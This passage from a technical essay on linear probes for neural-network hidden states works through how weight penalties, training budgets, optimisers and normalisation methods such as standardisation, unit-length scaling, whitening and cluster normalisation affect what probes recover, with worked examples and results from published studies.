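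Other kinds of regularisation treat scale differently. An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of each weight, can set weights to exactly zero. It removes features whose covariance with the label is too small, and this can include a feature with small values, since its covariance is necessarily small. Dropout, which sets random inputs to zero during training, can instead adjust to feature scale. Hastie shows that, for least squares, dropout is equivalent on average to a ridge penalty in which the penalty on each weight is proportional to the sum of its feature's squared values. If the features have a mean of zero, this penalty adjusts automatically to their scale. In Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiments, 40% dropout raised the linear probe's selectivity from 26.0 to 29.8 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

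### A probe with two features

The signal and nuisance features from the two-example case can also show how much accuracy is lost to a ridge penalty. The training set now has about 100 examples, split equally between the classes. The nuisance feature is normally distributed and unrelated to the label, but a chance correlation of about 0.1 is typical in a sample of this size. The signal feature still predicts the label perfectly, and the penalty per example is 0.01.

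Ridge regression needs the variances and covariances in the training set. The nuisance feature has a variance of 100 and a covariance with the label of 0.1 × 10 = 1. The signal feature has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance with the label of 0.01. The covariance between the two features is 0.1 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.01. Adding the penalty to each variance gives two equations for the nuisance weight w_n and the signal weight w_s:

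100.01 w_n + 0.01 w_s = 1

0.01 w_n + 0.0101 w_s = 0.01

The solution is w_n = 0.0099 and w_s = 0.98. For a new positive example, the signal contributes 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098 to the score. The nuisance feature, which is no longer correlated with the label, adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.0099 × 10 = 0.099. The noise is ten times as large as the signal, so the score has the right sign only 54% of the time.

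Without the penalty, the equations give w_n = 0 and w_s = 100. The probe then uses the signal feature alone and classifies every new example correctly.

Standardising also solves the problem, with the penalty still in place. Both features now have a variance of 1, and the equations become

1.01 w_n + 0.1 w_s = 0.1

0.1 w_n + 1.01 w_s = 1

The weights are w_n = 0.001 and w_s = 0.99. The signal is now about 1,000 times as large as the noise, and accuracy is effectively 100%.

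The same calculation with other penalties shows how abruptly the raw probe fails.

| Penalty per example | Signal weight kept by the raw probe | Raw accuracy | Standardised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 9% | 84% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 54% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 50.4% | 100% |

A penalty of 0.0001 halves the signal weight without reducing accuracy, because the signal still far exceeds the noise. A researcher who tried several penalties and kept the one with the best validation accuracy would therefore avoid the loss. This tuning is less reliable on real hidden states, which may contain many small directions that carry only noise. A penalty strong enough to suppress those directions would also suppress a small signal.

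More data would also help. With 10,000 examples, a typical chance correlation is 0.01, and the raw probe with a penalty of 0.01 would be 84% accurate. With a million examples, it would be almost perfect. The loss in this example comes from the combination of small feature scale, a penalty and a limited sample.

### What a short training budget does

A probe can lose the same signal without any explicit penalty if training stops too soon. Consider gradient descent on half the average squared error, starting from zero. For a direction with variance s² and covariance c with the label, each step changes the weight by

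η (c − s² w)

where η is the learning rate. The best weight is c/s², and each step multiplies the remaining distance from it by (1 − ηs²). After t steps, the probe has covered the fraction

1 − (1 − ηs²)^t

A higher learning rate would speed this up, but if ηs² exceeds 2 in any direction, each step overshoots by more than the previous error and the weights diverge. The learning rate must therefore stay below 2 divided by the largest variance, even for directions with little variance.

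In the two-feature example, the limit on the learning rate is 2/100 = 0.02. At a rate of 0.01, the probe fits the nuisance direction in one step. In the signal direction, ηs² is one millionth, so 1,000 steps move the weight only 0.1% of the way, to 0.1 when it should be 100, and accuracy is 50.4%. Accuracy would be about 85% after 100,000 steps, and reaching 99% would take roughly 210,000. On standardised features, the first step gives weights that classify almost every new example correctly.

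The table below compares this budget with a ridge penalty of 0.01 for directions of different sizes.

| Standard deviation of direction | Weight kept by ridge, λ = 0.01 | Weight fitted in 1,000 steps, η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 1 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.1% |

The bottom three rows cover the usual range of standard deviations that Zhou and colleagues found among RoBERTa Large's features. If those features were uncorrelated, a learning rate of 1 would suit the feature with the largest standard deviation, but the weight on the smallest would need about 10,000 steps to reach 63% of its final value. Correlation slows training further, because the variance along a direction that many features share can far exceed the variance of any one feature, which lowers the maximum learning rate.

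The two columns resemble each other because stopping early is itself a kind of weight penalty. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, studied gradient descent with infinitely small steps, where training time T is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. They proved that the weights at time T are exactly those that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on each direction of

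s² / (exp(Ts²) − 1)

This penalty is close to 1/T for directions with little variance and close to zero for directions with a lot of variance. In the example, T is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the signal direction has a penalty of about 0.1 and the nuisance direction has almost none. In the earlier table, a ridge penalty of 0.1 gave an accuracy of 50.4%, the same as stopping after 1,000 steps.

Early stopping and ridge regression aren't equivalent in general, but Ali and colleagues show that they are close. If λ is set to 1/T, the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of the ridge weights. Training a probe for a fixed number of steps therefore penalises small-scale directions, even if the probe is reported as having no regularisation.

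A large mean can also leave a probe with too few training steps, because the probe's constant term cancels the mean only once training has converged. Soudry and colleagues' limit on the learning rate depends on the largest singular value of the data matrix, which reflects means as well as variances. An outlier dimension with a mean of 180, like the one in XLNet, would keep a least-squares probe's learning rate below about 0.00006. At that rate, the probe would need around 16,000 steps to learn 63% of its final weight on a direction with a variance of 1. Subtracting the mean from the features removes its effect on the learning rate.

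### Why Adam has the same problem

Many probes use Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight separately. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, describe it as invariant to rescaling of the gradients, which might suggest that feature scale no longer matters. The update shows why it still does. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and changes the weight by about

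α · m / √v

where α is the learning rate. If a feature becomes 100 times smaller, so does the gradient for its weight. Both m and √v shrink by the same factor, and the step stays the same size, which is roughly α at most. But the weight that the feature needs has become 100 times larger, so the probe needs 100 times as many steps to reach it.

Adam partly corrects for small feature scale. Under ordinary gradient descent, a small feature's contribution to the score grows slowly for two reasons. Its gradient is small, so its weight grows slowly, and each unit of weight adds little to the score. Adam removes only the first problem. In the example, the signal feature is 1,000 times smaller than the nuisance feature. If both are equally correlated with the label, the signal feature's contribution initially grows a million times more slowly than the nuisance feature's under gradient descent, and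 1,000 times more slowly under Adam.

Kingma and Ba recommend a default learning rate of 0.001, and Hewitt and colleagues started their probes at this value. At that rate, the signal weight can reach about 1 after 1,000 steps, but it needs to reach 100. If the nuisance weight has settled by then, accuracy is about 54%. It would be about 87% after 10,000 steps and would pass 99% at around 19,000. Zhu and Rudzicz found that stopping before about 24,000 steps could harm a probe, which is consistent with these figures, although they did not isolate feature scale as the cause. *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (2026) tests the effect of scale more directly. Multiplying an untrained graph network's outputs by a single number raised the accuracy of a 100-step Adam probe from 82.3% to 90.6%.

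A higher learning rate works if all the features are small, but it works less well if their sizes differ. At a rate of 0.1, the signal weight could reach 100 in 1,000 steps, but the first step would move the nuisance weight to about 0.1, ten times its best value. When each step uses a different small batch of examples, the nuisance weight can keep fluctuating by a similar amount. Because the nuisance feature has a standard deviation of 10, it would then add noise about as large as the signal. *Probing Visual Concepts* searched learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.5 for its probes and chose the best on validation data. It also standardised the features, so no single rate had to serve features of very different sizes.

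### Is a low raw score really an error?

Some researchers would say that the raw probe's low score in the example is correct. Hewitt and Liang note that earlier work defended simple probes because they test for information that is easily accessible. In their own experiments, they used weight decay with strengths from 0.01 to 10, and limits of 1,500 to 50,000 training steps, to keep probes simple. If "accessible" means recoverable with small weights, a property that needs a weight of 100 on a feature that barely varies is not very accessible, so a low score is accurate.

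Usable information makes this position precise, because the observer's family of functions, V, can exclude probes with large weights. Suppose V contains only logistic probes whose weight vector has a length of at most 1. At its original scale, the signal feature in the example then provides 0.007 bits of usable information about the label, out of a possible 1 bit. After standardising, it provides 0.55 bits. Both figures are correct, but they measure what the probes in V can extract from the feature at different scales.

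In *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023) offer another definition of "easy to extract", which they formalise as the margin between classes. They prove that for two balanced, linearly separable classes with a margin of d, a linear probe can estimate mutual information with an error below e^(−d). But the proof doesn't limit the size of the weights, and multiplying them by 1,000 multiplies the margin by 1,000, so any separable property can have an arbitrarily large margin. The margin can distinguish accessible properties from inaccessible ones only once the length of the weights and the units of the features are fixed.

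The choice of units is the weakest part of the case for raw scores. In most current language models, multiplying the word vectors and every block's output by ten would leave the predictions practically unchanged, because the normalisation before each block would cancel the change. But it would affect a raw probe with a fixed penalty. In the two-feature example, multiplying both features by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty by 100, and accuracy rises from 54% to 100%. Two models that make practically the same predictions could therefore receive very different scores for the accessibility of the same property.

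Someone defending raw scores could tie the penalty to the average variance of the hidden states. This would cancel changes in scale that affect all features equally but preserve differences in scale between features, which might well matter to the network. But if accessibility means accessibility to the next block, the relevant scale includes the learned weights of the normalisation step, which neither raw nor standardised features include.

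Standardising does not necessarily put features in the right units either. *On the practice of rescaling covariates* (Sardy) proposes a rescaling that takes more of the data's structure into account than dividing by standard deviations does. It calls the usual argument for standardising before a penalised regression, that it compares like with like, "too simplistic". Standardising replaces one assumption about which weights are plausible with another, and the new assumption may suit a particular property better or worse.

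Accessibility also differs from accuracy. The best possible probe under the limit on weight length gives all its weight to the signal feature. Its scores are tiny, so it assigns probabilities close to 50%, but every score has the right sign and its accuracy is 100%. The raw ridge probe failed to find this best function in V and scored 54%, because it also picked up a chance correlation in a small training set. Hewitt and colleagues say they are not concerned with how many examples a probe needs to find that function. On their view, the missing 46 points are an estimation error.

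One could still argue that learning from few examples is part of what makes information accessible. Hewitt and colleagues mention a method by Voita and Titov that counts the bits needed to transmit both the labels and the probe, so a property that takes less effort to learn gets a better score. A training budget could serve as a rough substitute for this method, but in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, stopping training early was not a good way to tell linguistic information from memorised words. Of the six ways they tried to restrain probes, early stopping was one of only two that failed to produce probes with both high accuracy and high selectivity.

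A low raw score is therefore a defensible measure of accessibility if the researchers chose the limit on the weights in advance, had a reason for the features' units, and gathered enough data to find the best probe within that limit. A default penalty or an arbitrary number of training steps does not meet these conditions.

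## The normalisation methods, and what each keeps or discards

Standardisation is only one way to rescale hidden states before training a probe. The probe's data can be laid out as a table with one row for each hidden state and one column for each feature. Standardisation rescales the columns, and it is reversible if each column's mean and standard deviation are kept. Unit-length normalisation rescales the rows by dividing each hidden state by its length, which discards that length. Other methods mix columns or remove some directions.

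The four hidden states below have two features each. A and B are nouns, and C and D are verbs.

| Word | Raw | Standardised | Unit length | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun A | (17, 0.1) | (1.4, 0.2) | (1.000, 0.006) | (1, 1) |
| Noun B | (11, 0.7) | (0.2, 1.4) | (0.998, 0.064) | (1, −1) |
| Verb C | (9, −0.7) | (−0.2, −1.4) | (0.997, −0.078) | (−1, 1) |
| Verb D | (3, −0.1) | (−1.4, −0.2) | (0.999, −0.033) | (−1, −1) |

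In the raw data, feature 1 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, while feature 2 has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Either feature alone separates the nouns from the verbs.

### Rescaling columns

Standardising gives both features in the example a standard deviation of 1, so a weight penalty treats them equally. Their correlation remains 0.28.

Standardising gives every feature the same variance but keeps the correlations between features, so variance can still differ between directions in the space. If 100 features are perfectly correlated, the direction they share has a variance of 100 after standardising. BERT and RoBERTa contain large clusters of correlated features, so a probe trained on their standardised features still learns some directions much faster than others.

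Min-max scaling squeezes each feature into the range from 0 to 1:

x̃ = (x − min) / (max − min)

*Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (Sajjad, Alam and colleagues, 2021) includes min-max scaling among the four methods it compares on language models. Min-max scaling is also reversible, but it equalises ranges, and a single extreme value can set the range. Suppose 10,000 words have values of feature 1 like those in the table, and one more has a value of 1,000. Min-max scaling then squeezes the ordinary values into about 1.4% of the range. Standardising is less affected. The extreme value raises the standard deviation from 5 to about 11, so the ordinary values keep a little under half of their intended spread. Massive activations make this a practical problem for both methods.

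Batch normalisation standardises features while the probe trains, using the mean and variance of the current batch. When the probe is tested, it uses running averages of these instead. The estimated mean is typically off by 3% of a standard deviation with 1,024 examples in a batch, and by 18% with 32. The usual version also gives each feature a learned scale and offset, which probes don't need because the classifier's own weights and constant have the same effect.

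*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) uses the version without learned parameters to probe image models. As with standardising, the probe remains linear. The paper normalises the features so that the same training settings work for many variants of a model, which avoids having to search for a new learning rate for each one. Researchers who compare the layers of a language model face the same problem.

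*StableRep* (2023), another study of image models, found that the benefit of batch normalisation depended on how long the model had been pretrained. After 35 epochs, normalisation raised a linear probe's accuracy from 71.4% to 73.5%. After 105 epochs it made no useful difference, as accuracy was 75.2% with it and 75.4% without. The probes had no weight penalty, and the researchers tried nine learning rates, so neither a penalty nor a badly chosen learning rate explains the gain at 35 epochs. They conjecture that normalisation helps when pretraining has not converged.

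### When small features contain only noise

Dividing a feature by a tiny standard deviation enlarges its signal and noise equally, but also increases its influence relative to other features. In the two-feature probe with a weight penalty, this made the property recoverable because the small feature held the signal. It can do harm when the small feature is mostly noise.

A difference-in-means probe uses the average hidden state of one class minus the average of the other as its weights. Suppose one feature equals the label (+1 or −1) and 700 others are pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. With 1,000 training examples, the raw probe classifies almost every new example correctly, because the noise features are too small to matter. Standardising makes them 100 times larger. By chance, the class averages of each noise feature now differ by about 0.06, compared with 2 for the signal feature.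 Together, the 700 noise features add noise with a standard deviation of 1.7 to a signal of 2 in the probe's output, and accuracy falls to 88%.

With 10,000 examples, accuracy would be above 99.9% again. A least-squares probe trained to convergence would also avoid the drop in accuracy, since only the signal feature predicts the label exactly. Noise amplification is therefore mainly a risk for probes trained on little data or with a method that cannot down-weight useless features.

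Some features in BERT hardly vary, with standard deviations of around 10⁻¹⁰. Standardising multiplies them by about ten billion. Near 0.5, 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so variation this small around such a value could only come from rounding.

The usual protection is to add a small constant ε to the variance:

x̃ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

If ε is 10⁻⁵, a feature with a standard deviation of 0.01 is rescaled to 0.95, close to the target of 1, while one at 10⁻¹⁰ stays negligible. Researchers can also drop nearly constant features. Either way, they have to decide how little a feature must vary before they treat it as noise. Lampinen and colleagues' experiments show that a network can represent a property it has learned perfectly with very little variance.

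### Rescaling rows

Unit-length normalisation replaces a hidden state h with

h / ‖h‖, where ‖h‖ = √(Σ h_i²)

In the example, feature 1 accounts for nearly all of each vector's length, so it becomes roughly 1 for every word, and the difference between 17 and 3 almost disappears. A fifth word at (6, −0.2) would land on the same point as verb D at (3, −0.1). Feature 2 still separates the nouns from the verbs, but its values are now below 0.1, so the method does not solve the problem of small features.

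Standardising afterwards would not recover feature 1. It would enlarge the remaining variation, between 0.997 and 1.000, by a factor of about 850, but that variation only reflects the size of feature 2 relative to feature 1.

Unlike standardisation, row rescaling changes which boundaries a linear probe can draw. A probe on unit-length states computes w · h/‖h‖ + b. Multiplying by the length, which is always positive, leaves the sign of the score unchanged and gives

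w · h + b‖h‖

A linear probe on raw hidden states computes w · h + b. If each hidden state is first divided by its length, the probe computes w · h/‖h‖ + b, which gives the same decisions as w · h + b‖h‖. With the same weights, the two probes therefore differ only in the bias term, which is multiplied by the hidden state's length in the second. If b is zero, they make identical decisions. Discarding the length of every hidden state can therefore leave a probe's performance much the same.

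Unit-length normalisation can change how a probe trains more than it changes the decision boundaries the probe can learn. Without it, longer hidden states produce larger updates to the probe's weights, because each state's gradient is proportional to its values. Normalisation removes this imbalance, which matters most when a dataset mixes first tokens with ordinary ones. But the normalised vector for a first token with a massive activation still points almost entirely along one or two features.

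Normalising hidden states to length 1 can also strengthen the effect of a probe's weight penalty. If a state has 4,096 features, their typical size becomes 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, and a penalty that was mild for features of size 1 can become severe. Multiplying every normalised state by √4,096 = 64 avoids this.

### The model's own normalisation

The normalisation step before each block in most current language models is a version of row rescaling. The usual form, called RMSNorm, computes

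g_i · h_i / √((1/d) Σ h_j²)

where d is the number of features and g_i is a learned weight for each feature. Apart from g_i, this is the unit-length vector multiplied by √d. An older version, layer normalisation, also subtracts the average of the hidden state's own features first.

The model's own normalisation is therefore a principled choice for probing. Unit-length normalisation removes only the vector's length, which the next block does not receive anyway, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero. The learned weights g_i also come from the network, whereas the statistics used for standardising depend on the researcher's choice of dataset. A probe placed after the model's normalisation measures what the next block could extract with a weighted sum. The probe's input features may still be uneven, since g_i does not have to equalise them.

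The hidden state's length survives in the residual stream, which bypasses the block. A longer hidden state changes direction less when a block adds its output. Aparin and Gaintseva found evidence that length affects a model's behaviour. They pushed hidden states towards a concept, such as positive sentiment, while the model was generating text. At the strongest setting, this raised the model's perplexity to 152 times its normal value. Making the altered states 20% longer reduced this to 84 times, with little effect on how well the text expressed the concept.

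Probing after the model's own normalisation seems to bring only small gains. Von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, probed Llama 2 and Mistral models for truthfulness, humour and three other concepts. They used the normalised states because these gave marginally better accuracy in early experiments. Dividing these states by their length before logistic regression gave another marginal improvement. For an image model, *Elucidating the Role of Feature Normalization in IJEPA* (2025) reports no improvement from applying the model's final normalisation before a linear probe.

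### Does the length of a hidden state carry linguistic information?

Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, tested this on BERT and on GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. They averaged the word vectors in each sentence, taking BERT's from its final layer, and trained a small neural network with one hidden layer on ten tasks. These included predicting the tense of the main verb, the depth of the sentence's parse tree, and whether someone had swapped two neighbouring words.

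They removed the information in each sentence vector's length by rescaling the vector to a random length. They removed everything except the length by replacing the vector with a random one of the same length. They repeated each experiment 50 times and scored the probes so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Vector length alone carried some information. A probe given only the length of BERT's vectors scored 0.556 on detecting swapped words and 0.527 on detecting an out-of-place noun or verb, compared with 0.938 and 0.640 for the full vectors. For GloVe, length alone scored 0.548 on predicting the number of words in the sentence. But length alone scored at or near chance on most tasks, including tense and grammatical number. Removing the length from BERT's vectors lowered the score by no more than 0.005 on any task, so their direction held nearly all the information the probe could use.

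Averaging may have created some of this information. The squared length of an average equals the average dot product over all pairs of word vectors in the sentence, including each vector paired with itself, so it depends on how similar the vectors' directions are. A sentence vector's length can therefore carry information about the sentence even if every word vector has the same length, and these results do not transfer directly to probes on single tokens.

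Aparin and Gaintseva avoided averaging by using the last token of each prompt. They trained linear probes on raw hidden states, on unit-length states and on the length alone, with seven models and four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment (two datasets) and toxicity. The results for sentiment in short film reviews are typical:

| Model | Raw | Unit length | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 92.0% | 92.5% | 45.2% |
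| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 91.5% | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 71.6% | 71.0% | 48.8% |

Removing the length changed accuracy by at most 0.9 points across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, and the average change was close to zero. Probes trained on length alone scored between 45% and 58%.

Gemma is the most informative case because its hidden states varied most in length. At the layer where Aparin and Gaintseva steered the models, the standard deviation of these lengths was 53% of their mean, compared with 6 to 9% in the other models. Gemma's raw probes were also the least accurate, but unit-length normalisation did not help, which suggests that the uneven lengths were not the cause. The study did not test standardisation, so uneven feature scales could still be responsible.

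The result also depends on which tokens are used. In Qwen2.5 7B, the standard deviation of the vector lengths was 7% of their mean for last tokens but 479% for all prompt tokens, mainly because the first token's vector is so long. Row rescaling would change a dataset of all prompt tokens far more than one of last tokens.

One study appears to contradict this. Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2023), in *Learn or Recall?*, probed Pythia models for the intent behind a user's request, with 150 possible intents. An ordinary linear probe clearly beat a cosine probe, which scores class k by

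cos(w_k, h) = w_k · h / (‖w_k‖ ‖h‖)

They say the cosine probe is less accurate because it ignores the lengths of the hidden states. But the cosine formula also removes the length of each class's weight vector, which unit-length normalisation keeps. Their measurements suggest that the weights are the more likely cause, because the lengths of the model's output word vectors, which act as class weights during pretraining, varied more than those of the hidden states.

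A cosine also lies between −1 and 1. If the scores enter the softmax without a scaling factor, as the description suggests, the correct class can receive a probability of at most 4.7% when there are 150 classes. This maximum, e/(e + 149/e), requires a cosine of 1 for the correct class and −1 for the other 149. An ordinary probe on unit-length states has no such limit because its weights can grow. The Pythia result is therefore a reason for caution about cosine probes, but only weak evidence about whether the lengths of hidden states matter.

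The other two studies are easier to reconcile. Klubička and Kelleher found traces of information in the length of BERT's vectors, mainly about disrupted word order and out-of-place words. Aparin and Gaintseva found almost no information about truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity in the length of newer models' vectors. In both studies, removing length barely reduced the probe's performance. Neither study shows that this holds for grammatical properties of single words in current models, so researchers who probe for those should compare results with and without length.

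### Removing the top directions

In word vectors such as GloVe, a few directions account for much of the variance. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, proposed removing them in three steps:

1. Compute the mean μ of all the vectors and subtract it from each one.
2. Find the principal components u_1, u_2 and so on, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much variance they account for.
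3. Subtract each vector's part along the first D components.

The result is

h′ = (h − μ) − Σ_{i ≤ D} (u_i · (h − μ)) u_i

*Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) gives this form. The original algorithm uses h instead of h − μ inside the sum, which shifts every vector by the same amount. A probe's constant term can offset that shift.

Mu and Viswanath suggest setting D to about one hundredth of the number of features, which means 3 for a typical word vector and 7 or 8 for BERT Base. They justify the removal by showing that the first two components largely reflect word frequency. With the new vectors, agreement between similarity scores and human ratings rose by 2.3 points on average, and neural text classifiers improved in 34 of 40 comparisons.

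This method poses a risk for a linear probe that standardising does not, because it permanently deletes directions, along with any property they encode. In the four-word example, the top component is almost identical to feature 1. Removing it leaves the nouns at −0.10 and 0.67 and the verbs at −0.67 and 0.10, so no threshold can separate them, although a threshold on either raw feature could.

The same could happen in a language model, where outlier dimensions can encode the answer to a task. Even word frequency can be a clue to part of speech, since articles and prepositions are among the most common words. A researcher might want to remove that clue, but a lower probe score afterwards would not show that the model lacks information about part of speech.

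Sajjad and colleagues group the removal of the top principal components with methods that act on single features, but a principal component usually combines many features. Removing the directions with the largest variance allows a higher learning rate, which helps a probe that is trained only briefly. The remaining directions keep their original scales, so those with low variance are still small relative to the others.

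### Whitening

Whitening goes further than standardising by giving every direction a variance of 1. It subtracts the mean and multiplies by a matrix W:

z = W(h − μ), with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. One choice, PCA whitening, rotates the data onto its principal components and divides each by its standard deviation. Other choices of W give the same points in a different rotation.

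Whitening moves the four words in the example to the corners of a square. After standardising, noun A was 1.7 units from noun B and 2.3 from verb C. After whitening, both distances are 2. The nouns are still linearly separable from the verbs, and whitening is reversible, but A is no longer closer to B than to C.

Losing these distances can lower a probe's accuracy. In *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024) whitened sentence vectors from eight models and trained linear classifiers on seven datasets. Accuracy fell in 55 of the 56 cases. The exception was a BERT-based model whose accuracy rose from 82.66% to 82.80% on one dataset. The table shows accuracy for three of the models before and after whitening, averaged over five types of whitening.

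| Model | Features | Film reviews (10,664 examples) | Product reviews (3,777) | Question types (5,956) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 768 | 81.0 → 78.8 | 86.2 → 82.2 | 86.7 → 83.7 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 1,536 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 93.1 → 83.3 | 92.2 → 84.8 |
| LLaMA | 4,096 | 87.1 → 75.9 | 90.4 → 60.8 | 90.3 → 60.8 |

Forooghi and colleagues highlight the 11-point loss on film reviews, but LLaMA lost almost 30 points on the other two datasets in the table. The average loss over all seven datasets was between 2.5 and 4 points for models with 768 features and about 14 or 15 points for those with 4,096. The overall conclusion was the same for logistic regression, support vector machines and random forests.

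After whitening, a least-squares probe behaves like an unregularised one, whatever penalty or number of training steps the researcher chooses. Because every direction has a variance of 1, a ridge penalty shrinks all the weights by the same factor, 1/(1 + λ). With balanced classes, this leaves the signs of the scores unchanged, so the penalty no longer protects against noise. Stopping gradient descent early doesn't change the signs either, because every direction learns at the same speed.

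Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, make the same point about training time. Ordinary gradient descent first learns the high-variance directions, which often contain more signal, whereas whitening makes it fit signal and noise together. When there are more examples than features, the final least-squares solution is the same with or without whitening, but whitening can reduce a probe's accuracy if training stops earlier.

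They predict that the damage grows as the number of features approaches the number of examples. In least squares with n examples and d normally distributed features, a standard formula is that errors in the estimated weights increase the squared prediction error by a fraction d/(n − d − 1). With 10,000 examples, the increase is 8% for 768 features and 69% for 4,096.

LLaMA's results mostly fit this account. Accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points on the four datasets with more than 8,500 examples, and by nearly 30 on the two with 3,777 and 5,956. The exception is the smallest dataset, with 1,513 examples, where accuracy fell by 5 points, though raw accuracy there was only 72%.

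When features outnumber examples, whitening the training and test examples together puts every vector at right angles to every other. The training examples then carry no information about the test examples, and Wadia and colleagues prove that a model trained by gradient descent cannot generalise at all. LLaMA has more features than the product-review dataset has sentences, which may be why its accuracy on that two-class task fell to 60.8%.

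Whitening also amplifies noise more than standardising does. If two standardised features have a correlation of 0.99, the standard deviation along the direction of their difference is only 0.1. Whitening scales up that direction tenfold, including any noise in it, while standardising leaves it unchanged. With hundreds of correlated features, the standard deviation along some directions can be far smaller than that of any single feature.

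Whitening may still suit some linguistic probes. Forooghi and colleagues tested it on sentence classification, where examples are scarce, but part-of-speech tagging has many more. Hewitt and Liang's 40,000 training sentences, at perhaps 20 words each, would provide about 800 words for each of ELMo's 1,024 features, and Wadia and colleagues expect little harm when examples greatly outnumber features. But standardising solves the problem of small features with less risk, so whitening needs a specific justification, such as a signal hidden in the difference between two correlated features.

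### Normalising within clusters

A further method splits the hidden states into clusters and standardises each cluster separately:

h̃ = (h − μ_c) / σ_c

where μ_c and σ_c are the feature means and standard deviations in cluster c. This removes the differences between clusters, which can be useful if they reflect something irrelevant.

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) introduced cluster normalisation for probes trained without labels. One such probe, Contrast-Consistent Search, uses pairs of texts that differ only in the proposed answer, such as the same film review labelled "positive" and "negative". It is trained to find a direction that classifies one text in each pair as clearly true and the other as clearly false. Without labels, the probe can pick up any other prominent difference in the data instead of the difference between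 right and wrong answers.

Laurito and colleagues created such a difference by adding one random word to half of the prompts and another to the rest. With ordinary standardisation, the probe on Mistral 7B identified the sentiment of reviews with 53% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Normalising within clusters raised this to 77%. In a separate test on true and false claims, where the prompts contained no deliberate distraction, normalising within clusters changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point.

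A poor choice of clusters can erase the property completely. If a clustering algorithm put the two nouns from the example in one cluster and the two verbs in another, noun A and verb C would both become (1, −1), and noun B and verb D would both become (−1, 1). Laurito and colleagues reduce this risk by clustering on the average of the two texts in each pair, which should cancel the difference between a right and a wrong answer. An ordinary dataset of words and tags has no such pairs, so this averaging can't be applied to it.

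A probe trained with labels also needs the method less. In the random-word experiment, supervised logistic regression reached 94% because it could learn from the labels which differences to ignore. Each cluster has its own means and standard deviations, so a single linear probe on the normalised data corresponds to a different linear function of the raw hidden states in each cluster. A high score would therefore no longer show that the property is linearly decodable from the hidden states themselves.

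## What normalisation changed in experiments on language models

The warning that linear probes can underestimate the information in unnormalised hidden states comes mainly from one study by Sajjad and colleagues. They used the same four 12-layer models as Timkey and van Schijndel: BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and GPT-2. They had noticed that feature variance changed from layer to layer, particularly in the first and last layers, and was very high in GPT-2's middle layers. Comparisons between unnormalised layers may therefore reflect differences in variance as well as in what the layers encode.

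Sajjad and colleagues tested standardisation, min-max scaling, unit-length normalisation and the removal of the top principal components. To build one vector for each word at each layer, they took 50 to 200 Wikipedia sentences containing the word, ran them through the model, normalised the word's hidden states and averaged the results. They compared these vectors directly in tests of word meaning, and also fed them to a classifier they trained on sentence tasks.

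### Word similarity and analogy

For their tests of word meaning, Sajjad and colleagues used seven datasets of human similarity ratings and three of analogies, in which the task is to complete "a is to b as c is to ...". They compared the human ratings with the cosine similarity of the word vectors.

Standardising helped most in the upper layers. In XLNet's last layer, it raised the average score over all the datasets from 0.458 to 0.651, while removing the top components raised it to 0.556. Nearly all of the gain from standardising came from the similarity ratings, where scores rose by 0.13 to 0.35. Analogy scores rose by only about 0.02, and on one analogy dataset the raw last layer matched or beat every other raw layer. The raw vectors therefore held information about word meaning, even though their cosine similarities agreed poorly with human ratings.

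In BERT, whether standardising raised or lowered scores depended on the layer. On MEN, one of the similarity datasets, it raised the score from 0.643 to 0.744 in the last layer but lowered it from 0.617 to 0.588 in the embedding layer, which holds the model's initial word vectors. Removing the top components helped in BERT's lower layers, and combining it with standardisation gave the best results overall.

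The other two methods did not help. Unit-length normalisation left the scores unchanged to two decimal places, which is unsurprising because cosine similarity ignores length. Normalising before averaging can only change how much each sentence contributes to the average. Min-max scaling made the scores worse, probably because it makes every value positive, so all the vectors point in broadly similar directions.

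RoBERTa is the main exception to the benefit of standardising. Its scores improved in layers 1 to 10 but dropped suddenly in the last two. Sajjad and colleagues suggest that standardising amplified noise in these two layers because their variance is extremely low.

### Lexical style

Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2023) found a similar benefit for single words in *Representation of Lexical Stylistic Features in Language Models' Embedding Space*. They looked for directions that represent complexity, formality and figurativeness. For complexity, they took seven pairs such as "help" and "assist", subtracted the simpler expression's vector from the more complex one's, and averaged the differences. They scored a new text by averaging the cosine similarity between each of its words and this direction. They then tested whether the scores could pick out the more complex, formal or figurative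 of two texts with similar meanings.

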